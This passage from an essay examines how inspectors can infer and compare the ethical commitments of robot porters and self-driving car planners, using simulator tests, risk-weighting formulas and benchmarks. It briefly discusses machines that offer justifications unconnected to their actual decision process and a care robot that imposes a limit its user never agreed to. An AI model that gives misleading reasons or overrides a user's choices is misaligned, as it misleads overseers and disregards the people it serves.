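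This objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. However, engineers routinely deal with reversed signs without confusion. A planner that minimises a cost function makes the same choices as one that maximises the function multiplied by −1, and nobody describes the first as trying to maximise the cost and failing. Engineers assume that a program's goal is whatever it searches for. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" because nobody can derive them from observation alone. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what somebody wants. An inspector can still distinguish a robot's values from its flaws, but should state the assumption used to do so.

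Knowing a robot's planner rules out many of the reward functions that might explain its behaviour, and for some robots the code is public. But *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes too far in claiming that behaviour and a known planner are together enough to deduce the reward. A planner that ignores its reward function behaves the same whatever that function is, and even with a perfect planner, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

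The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) covers work in which observing an irrational agent, with a correct model of its irrationality, led to better inferences about its preferences than observing a rational agent would have. For example, a short-sighted porter might start down a blocked corridor because it is less crowded, and so reveal a preference for empty space. A porter that planned further ahead would have taken the other corridor whether or not it had that preference. But a correct model is hard to get. Skalse notes that a 2019 attempt to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps met significant practical problems.

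### Reasons given afterwards

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reject a machine's own justifications as evidence, so the reasons a language model states wouldn't count. They call behaviour "ethical imitation" if it seems to follow an ethical theory that the machine doesn't implement. They expected this to be common in the early years of machine ethics, because most engineers in the field were trying to make machines *appear* ethical. It can also happen by accident, if a learning algorithm produces behaviour that conforms to virtue ethics.

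Dyrkolbotn and colleagues start from deontic content, meaning which acts are required, permitted or forbidden. Since several theories can justify the same act, a machine with what they call a "rationalisation engine" could cite a theory that had no part in producing the act. They conclude that reasons are no guide at all to the causal chain that led to an accident, which is what investigators need to know.

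This conclusion goes too far, because investigators can test many stated reasons. If the model outputs that the porter stopped because the patient looked frightened, they can rerun the scene with a calm patient. If the porter still stops, the patient's apparent fright wasn't needed to make it stop. If, in many similar pairs of scenes, the porter stops for the frightened patient and drives on when the patient is calm, the stated reason has some support, although the model may be responding to something that usually accompanies fright, such as a raised hand.

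### A car that brakes and never swerves

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose code makes it avoid hitting people whenever possible. They warn against concluding that the car has reasoned that a pedestrian's life matters more than a passenger's. A similar example shows how much an inspector can find out by experiment. Suppose a car always brakes when somebody is in its way and never swerves onto the pavement, even when the pavement is empty and braking will not prevent a collision. At least three designs would do this:

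- A strict rule removes every path that enters the pavement.
- A heavy penalty makes such paths expensive.
- The planner generates only paths that stay in the lane, so it never considers a swerve.

Let the cost of a path be 1,000 for each person hit, plus 5,000 if the path enters the pavement and the design has the penalty. With one person in the road, the car with the penalty brakes, because braking costs 1,000 and swerving costs 5,000. An inspector can try three tests in a simulator, keeping the pavement empty:

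| Test | Strict rule | Heavy penalty | No swerves generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes by putting ten people in the road | Brakes | Swerves | Brakes |
| Inspect the candidate paths | Swerves appear, then the rule removes them | Swerves appear with a cost of 5,000 | No swerves appear |
| Set any pavement penalty to zero and rerun with one person | Brakes | Swerves | Brakes |

Raising the stakes distinguishes the two designs only if the penalty is low enough. With a penalty of 5 million, the car would swerve only to avoid more than 5,000 people, so on any real street it would behave like the car with the strict rule. This is Dreier's recipe in practice, with a very large weight in place of an absolute prohibition. If a later software update raises the weight on hitting one person from 1,000 to 10 million, the car with the penalty will swerve to save a single pedestrian, but the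 car with the strict rule still will not.

The list of candidate paths can also be misleading. If a programmer puts the strict rule inside the software that generates the paths, no swerves will appear on the list. The inspector can then replace the pavement with an empty traffic lane. If the car swerves, the design was excluding the pavement in particular. If it still brakes, its planner may not generate swerves at all.

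Changing the penalty identifies the car that has one but doesn't distinguish the other two. To tell those apart, the inspector can delete the strict rule or add swerves to the planner that lacked them. If adding swerves makes the car swerve, only the missing option had kept it off the pavement. If the car still brakes, the design also contains a rule or penalty that had no effect while the planner lacked swerves. Because one safeguard can hide another, the inspector should remove them together as well as one at a time.

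These tests don't show why anyone chose the design. Three engineers could each have written the strict rule for a different reason. One might have believed that nobody may endanger bystanders to save others, another might have calculated that cars on pavements would kill more people than they saved, and a third might just have followed the traffic code.

### What opening a design resolves

An inspector can examine a robot's design, copy it, and run the copies through the same moment with one thing changed, which is impossible with a person. This solves much of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer sees only behaviour. For example, an inspector could make a copy of Winfield's hesitating robot keep to its first choice for five seconds. If the copy then saved one of the two proxy humans far more often, most of the original robot's failures would be due to poor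 planning rather than to placing a low value on rescue.

Some of the problem remains even with complete access. The planner in Landuyt's study looked three seconds ahead. Suppose the porter would treat patients more gently if it looked ten seconds ahead, but would need a more expensive processor to do so. The three-second limit could then be described as a flaw in planning or as a decision to put low cost above patients' comfort. A rerun can measure the limit's effect on patients, but it can't show which description is right. Patients get the same treatment either way, but the descriptions call for different fixes: a better processor for the first and a different budget for the second.

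An inspector can also copy a trained model and test it on as many variations of a scene as necessary. But retraining a copy to swerve could also change the rest of its driving, so comparing it with the original wouldn't isolate the effect of one priority.

Inspectors often won't get this far. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn that intellectual property protection may prevent outsiders from finding out how a machine decides. Regulators could require companies to run agreed tests on copies and hand over the results, which would keep most of the code private. But outsiders would have to trust that the company tested the version it sells.

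### Whose commitment it is

Suppose the tests show that the car never swerves because its planner generates no swerves. The design then puts the safety of people on the pavement ahead of the safety of people in the road, but that doesn't mean anyone believed in that priority. The engineer may have left swerves out to save computing time, and the company may not have known.

Attributing the priority to the engineer requires evidence of what the engineer knew and could have done instead, while attributing it to the company requires evidence of the company's decisions. If a tester reported the missing swerves and managers released the car anyway, the company accepted the priority, whatever the engineer intended. It may have had a decent reason, such as that a safe fix would have taken a year. After the Tempe crash, investigators could attribute to Uber itself the decision to use one operator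 instead of two, because Uber had explained it.

Often more than one company is involved in a design. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that blame may fall on the company responsible for a machine's ethical reasoning rather than on its manufacturer. But a commitment can also come from an interaction between components that neither company planned. For example, a supplier's planner might generate swerves onto the pavement that the car maker's steering limits rule out, even though neither company decided anything about pavements. Someone still has to test the combination, and the car maker is in the best position to do so.

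The commitment belongs to the device only in the sense that the device acts on it. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between treating something as having preferences to predict its behavior and treating it that way to satisfy those preferences. A car inspector has a third purpose, which is to tell people how the car will act toward them and who can change that. The inspector can do this without deciding whether the car has a point of view.

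Unintended effects count as commitments of a design if they recur in its copies and favour one thing people value over another. The missing swerves qualify. A loose cable in one car does not, because the fault is in that car, not in the design. A missing minus sign that made every porter steer towards patients would be a fault in the design but not a commitment, because it would help neither the patients nor the deliveries.

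Even that last judgement depends on the normative assumption that nobody values frightening patients. That assumption is easy to accept, but others are not. Suppose a robot porter waits unusually long whenever it meets someone in a wheelchair, because its camera software is slow to recognise wheelchairs. Some wheelchair users may welcome the extra room, while others may feel singled out. The hospital can find the cause of the wait in the code, but it will have to ask wheelchair users whether the wait does them any good.

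## Comparing designs on ethical grounds

A hospital that has identified the ethical commitments of two porter robots may still not know which one to buy. Engineers have tried to answer such questions by measurement, mostly for self-driving cars, because a car exposes several people at once to risks that software can estimate.

### Three planners in 683 traffic scenarios

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared three versions of one planner. In each version the car tries to follow its route at a set speed while keeping its "risk cost" low. Risk here means the expected severity of a collision, so a likely scrape can count as much as an unlikely smash. The versions differ in whose risk enters the cost:

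- egoistic cost = average risk to the car from each other road user
- altruistic cost = average risk to each other road user from the car
- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The car and another driver can face different risks because they have different information. A driver may not see a car overtaking through her blind spot, so she is unsure where it will go, even if the car's sensors track her perfectly. The planner estimates this uncertainty and counts it toward her risk.

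The team took 683 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Of these, 547 were set at a T-junction, 71 involved merging, and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. The team ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, with the other drivers' uncertainty set to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

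Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that a car's planner must consider every road user's perspective for traffic to be ethical. Their simulations are too artificial to support such a broad conclusion. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not brake or swerve in response to the car. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what drivers expect a car to do are still at an early stage. That setting changed how the car drove. In one merge, the collective planner sped up and took a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when it was moderate or high. An engineer who chose the setting for a real car would therefore be deciding how assertively it drives.

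Another problem is that the team's main measure, overall traffic risk, was the collective cost, which they had built the collective planner to minimise. A planner will usually do well on the quantity it minimises, and at the T-junction each of the three planners came first by its own standard. The egoistic planner achieved the lowest risk for the car, the altruistic planner the lowest risk for everyone else, and the collective planner the lowest overall risk.

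The sizes of the changes are more informative because the formulas did not guarantee them. Making other people safer could have raised the car's own risk by 50% instead of 9%. The formulas also did not guarantee that the altruistic planner would do worse overall than the egoistic one.

### How much the car's own risk has to count

An invented example with similar numbers shows what a verdict depends on:

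| | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Design B | 1.08 | 0.85 |

Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to the car's risk. Design A then scores 1.00 whatever *w* is, and design B scores

1.08*w* + 0.85(1 − *w*) = 0.85 + 0.23*w*

Lower scores are better, so B is preferable as long as *w* is below 0.15/0.23, or about 65%. Someone would prefer A only if they considered risk to the car nearly twice as bad as the same amount of risk to others.

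The case for B assumes that the two 1.00s in the table stand for the same amount of risk. They may not, if each figure is relative to what that party faced under design A. Suppose the car's risk under A is three times everyone else's. The totals are then 3 + 1 = 4 for A and 3.24 + 0.85 = 4.09 for B, so A has the lower total with equal weights. The number of people matters too. Suppose instead that the 1.00s are equal, but the car endangers five others equally and B lowers the risk to each of them from 1.00 to 0.85. A is then better only if the car's risk counts more than nine times as much as each of theirs.

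Some people would also refuse to add up the risks. If a manufacturer must ask passengers before exposing them to extra danger for other people's benefit, B is unacceptable however the risks are weighted.

### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to avoid relying on a single principle. For every candidate path, their planner estimates each road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies five principles:

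| Principle | Effect on the choice of path |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Keeps the average risk low |
| Equality | Keeps the differences between people's risks small |
| Maximin | Keeps the greatest possible harm low, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of people who cause the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Excludes paths above a limit unless there is no alternative |

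The planner combines the first four principles in a weighted sum. The team tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weights as an example. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, reducing their risk by more than it raised the car's. The simulated accidents were few but showed broadly the same pattern, although the ethical and selfish planners did about equal harm to some people outside the car.

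Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised this work. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other. Opposition alone isn't much of an objection, since designers need weights precisely because principles conflict. But the published formulas also lead to a result that hardly anyone would defend. Imagine two paths that are alike except in these risks:

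| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to car | Average | Difference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 1.55 | 2.9 | 4.45 |
| Path 2 | 3% | 3% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With equal weights, the planner takes path 2, where the cyclist's risk is 30 times as high as on path 1 and nobody is safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. Under the formulas, raising the safest person's risk lowers the total cost whenever the equality principle has more than half the weight of the Bayes principle, however many road users there are. Such a pair of paths may be rare on real roads, but ranking designs by this total would sometimes favour the more dangerous one.

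Tolksdorf and colleagues are partly right to object that the planner ignores how risk differs between road users. It leaves out differences in what people know about each other's movements. But its formula for harm includes the mass of both vehicles, so if a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne lorry, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the lorry's and the harm to the car's passengers is greater. We can't tell from these studies which team's planner is fairer, because Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only versions of their own, although both teams used CommonRoad.

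### Overtaking a cyclist

Other designers score how satisfied each party would be. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means entering the oncoming lane. Their supervisor, a program that monitors the planner, gives three parties a score from 0 to 1:

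- The policymaker's score falls as the car crosses the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further once it has been that close for 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for another path, and the planner can then give the forbidden lane a lower penalty. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the car overtook the cyclist, and the trip took 18 seconds.

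Suryana and colleagues think the second car better reflects a balance of human reasons. Someone who believes a car should obey traffic law even when its driver is impatient would prefer the first. The researchers acknowledge that the supervisor detects conflicts without resolving them. In their experiment, the lower penalty for using the forbidden lane resolved the conflict. The scores also return to 1 once the car is back in its own lane, so an inspector who checked only the end of each run would see perfect scores for the car that broke the rule.

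Comparing the scores, which all run from 0 to 1, depends on a single constant. The team used 0.2 to set how fast every score falls, whether the formula measures metres or seconds, so crossing the centre line by one metre lowers the policymaker's score exactly as much as one second of waiting beyond the limit lowers the driver's. If the team had measured the crossing in feet and kept 0.2, the policymaker's score would have fallen about three times as fast. Studies of cyclists and drivers give some support to the thresholds of 8 metres and 10 seconds, but no such study could show that a metre over the line should count the same as a second of extra waiting.

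### Whether stated and unstated designs can share a scale

Suppose the hospital is choosing between a porter robot with a written rule never to come within half a metre of a patient and one with the two unexplained weights. It can send both along the same corridor 100 times and record how close they come to patients, how late they arrive and how many patients step back. The hospital can make these measurements whether or not anyone wrote down a rule.

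Testing whether each robot follows its own rules, by contrast, can favor the worse robot. If the first porter comes too close in 3 runs and the second does so in 20, the first has three recorded violations and the second has none, because it has no rule about distance. A buyer who compared violations would choose the second porter, and manufacturers would learn to promise less. Giving extra points for written rules could instead reward a firm for admirable rules that its robot can't follow.

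The hospital should therefore report separately on how a robot treats people and how well its makers have explained it. Both matter, but clear explanations don't make up for frightening a patient. Ethics2Vec can place both porters on one map because it requires only their errors, but the map doesn't show which direction is better.

### Why a general ranking is so hard

Choosing what to measure often means choosing an ethical theory. Suppose one robot porter delivers urgent medicines several minutes sooner than another but sometimes passes patients too closely, while the other always keeps its distance but is often late. A consequentialist might favour the faster robot, and an evaluator who only adds up harm is already using a consequentialist standard. Someone who thinks patients have a right to their space would favour the slower one. A care ethicist might reject both if neither responds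 when a patient flinches.

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveyed attempts to build ethics into machines and found no consensus on the best ethical theory, programming technique or way to test the result.

The setting can also reverse a comparison between designs, as it may have done when hospital and care-home staff judged the same porter videos. The driving simulations are a clearer example. In the merging scenarios, the altruistic planner covered more distance than the egoistic one when other drivers' uncertainty was low, averaging about 100 metres against 93. At the T-junction it covered less distance than the egoistic one, with 46 metres against 52 when uncertainty was high. A buyer who cared about progress would therefore choose a different planner for a motorway than for a town.

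Even people who share a list of values may rank them differently. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (2021), Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione compiled requirements such as safety, privacy and fairness, and then each ranked them for six kinds of robot, including medical, military and industrial ones. Their rankings varied by kind of robot and by person. Three people are a tiny sample, but they had worked on the list together, so strangers would probably agree less.

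Finally, the designs being compared may be of different kinds. Nallur's table covers ten implementations, some of them robots and others purely formal systems for reasoning about values. Researchers had tested three with users and five in simulation, and four in neither way. A set of rules that has never run in a robot has had no chance to fail by missing a child in a camera image or braking too late, so it will look better on paper than a working machine. To compare the two fairly, researchers would install the rules in the same robot as the existing software and then test both.

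### The moral Turing test

One way to avoid choosing a theory is to compare machines with people. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In a moral Turing test, the conversation is about right and wrong. Colin Allen and two co-authors discussed the idea in 2000, along with a variant in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The variant is fairer to a machine that the judge can identify only because it behaves better than a person would.

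Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that moral Turing tests are not enough. A test based on imitation can reward deception, pass a machine that reasons badly, and accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of. A porter robot's language model, for example, could answer every question about patients' dignity well while the robot hurried past them. Human conduct is also a poor standard where people behave badly. If the human porters on a ward always rush, a robot that rushes too will pass.

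Arnold and Scheutz would rather have designers make a system transparent, build explicit norms into its decisions, and verify that it follows them. This approach gives better evidence about a particular machine, since an inspector can find out which norm failed and why. But verification can't show that the norms are good, and it works much better for designs with stated ethics than for those without. An inspector could verify little about the porter with the two unexplained weights until somebody wrote down the norms it ought to follow.

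A test based on movement would at least treat both kinds of design alike. Researchers could record human and robot porters passing patients, replace all of them with dots on a floor plan, and ask judges which porter treated the patient worse. Eloquent answers couldn't mislead the judges, but without seeing the patient's face they would miss some of what makes a close pass frightening.

### The dispute over ethics benchmarks

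In AI research, a benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible.

They mainly object to using moral dilemmas as test questions for machines. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers design such cases to bring out the tension between theories, not to have a right answer, so a machine's response can't be marked right or wrong.

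Surveys don't supply the missing answers. The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The results show the average opinion of the people who happened to play, and it doesn't follow that a car ought to act on that opinion.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts. Even if there are such facts, a robot will encounter rare situations that no set of test cases contains, and a rare ethical failure can be disastrous.

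Nallur had already given the engineers' side of the argument, which is that they need some objective test. He expected them to keep using dilemmas until somebody proposed an alternative. That need explains why engineers want a benchmark, but it doesn't show that dilemmas can serve as one.

A better reply is that most of what a porter robot does involves no dilemma. Nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't knock over a patient to save two seconds, and a set of such cases could expose a bad design even though it couldn't rank two decent ones. Another is that a useful benchmark doesn't need a single correct answer that exists independently of people. LaCroix and Luccioni mention machine translation as an established subject of benchmarks. A sentence can have many good translations, but people can still tell good systems from bad ones.

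Rare errors limit what a test score can show, but the score is still useful. A robot that makes a grave error once in 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of making none in 1,000 test cases. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a robot that fails 50 of the 1,000 cases certainly has a problem.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose talking about values instead of ethics, because anyone who mentions values has to say which values and whose. This is good advice, and many of the tests they criticise would still be useful if they were named for what they measure. A result such as "agrees with 88% of the judgements of 40 nurses at this hospital" is meaningful in a way that "88% ethical" is not. The benchmarks for robot constitutions also measure agreement with people's judgements, so readers should interpret their percentages the same way.

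Dilemmas are also useful because, like the simulator tests on the car that never swerves, they can reveal a difference between two designs without rating either one.

### What can still be compared

A comparison is safest when one design is better in every respect. If one robot porter keeps farther from patients, arrives sooner and startles fewer people than another, nobody needs weights to choose between them. The same reasoning can be used to check scoring systems. If a formula gives a higher score to a path that leaves one person worse off and nobody better off, as the five-principle planner's can, it needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare designs.

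Such clear wins become rare as the list of criteria grows. If each criterion were a coin toss, one of two designs would win on all three criteria a quarter of the time, but on all ten only about once in 500 times. The collective planner didn't beat the egoistic one on every criterion, because the car's own risk went up. A short list makes a clear win more likely, but perhaps only because it omits a criterion on which the winner does badly.

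When neither design is better on every criterion, evaluators can try a range of weights. In the invented example, design B scores higher whenever the weight given to the car is below about 65%. People who disagree about whether that weight should be 30% or 60% can therefore still agree on B. If their views range from 50% to 80%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, but it shows that they disagree about whether the weight should be above or below about 65%.

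The measurements also need a range. If the collective planner reduced other people's risk by only 8.4% and raised the car's by 8.7%, the break-even weight would be 49%, assuming the same starting risks. With the most favourable figures, 22.3% and 7.5%, it would be 75%. A verdict that holds only for the favourable figures depends on the uncertainty that the researchers set by hand.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), a companion to the cyclist study, gives each party an adjustable weight, which makes this kind of test straightforward. It also adds a balance function meant to prevent a path from scoring well by ignoring one party altogether. This is a sensible safeguard, but someone has to choose the function's strength, so evaluators should vary that too.

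Another remedy is to ask the people the robot will affect, in the place where it will work. They know things a general ranking leaves out, such as how narrow a corridor feels to somebody with a walking frame. Their judgement has limits, because a week's trial won't include the rare emergency, and a majority may be content with a robot that treats a few people badly. The hospital also has to ask both the managers who buy a porter robot and the patients who step aside for it, since they may value its speed very differently.

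*An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) discusses a poll about a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and kill its passenger. Of the respondents, 77% said engineers lacked the moral authority to decide what the car should do. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the passenger or lawmakers should decide. Millar warns that even a strong majority wouldn't by itself justify a design. Kirchmair and Paulo, who criticised the five-principle planner, have since written a book on regulating self-driving cars, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. The book draws on moral theory and human rights as well as public opinion. This gives some protection to people whom a vote would leave out, although the three sources can still conflict.

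Millar's remedy is a 12-section form that designers fill in for one robot feature at a time. The worked example is a care robot in the home of Mia, an alcoholic recovering from a broken pelvis and arm. She can't fetch a drink herself, and the robot refuses to bring another when it determines that she has had enough. Mia had chosen to recover at home so that she could live normally, and she never agreed to this limit, though a manufacturer might see it as a sensible safety measure. The form asks designers to describe what users will experience, list several possible designs, say how far each respects the user's autonomy, and give reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

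Millar thinks the form should be proportional, with more scrutiny for a feature that could cause serious harm than for a trivial one. It also covers "moral users", meaning anyone whose moral situation the robot changes. That could include a patient who meets a porter robot in the corridor but never gives it an order. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had argued that only trained ethicists could do such evaluations. Millar replies that ethicists are scarce, and that engineers with some training can handle the common cases and call in an ethicist for the hard ones. This seems right for a porter robot's speed limit, but less so for a car that may have to endanger its own passenger.

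The form works equally well whether or not a design's ethics are stated, because it starts from what happens to people. It also raises the question, not addressed in the driving simulations, of whether passengers have agreed to bear about 8% more risk for the benefit of others. It doesn't produce a score, and Millar accepts that the outcome can vary with local customs. Two hospitals could fill it in carefully for the same pair of robot porters and buy different ones. A patient who disagreed with either choice could read the reasons and dispute them, which wouldn't be possible if the hospital had only a total of 0.965 to show her.
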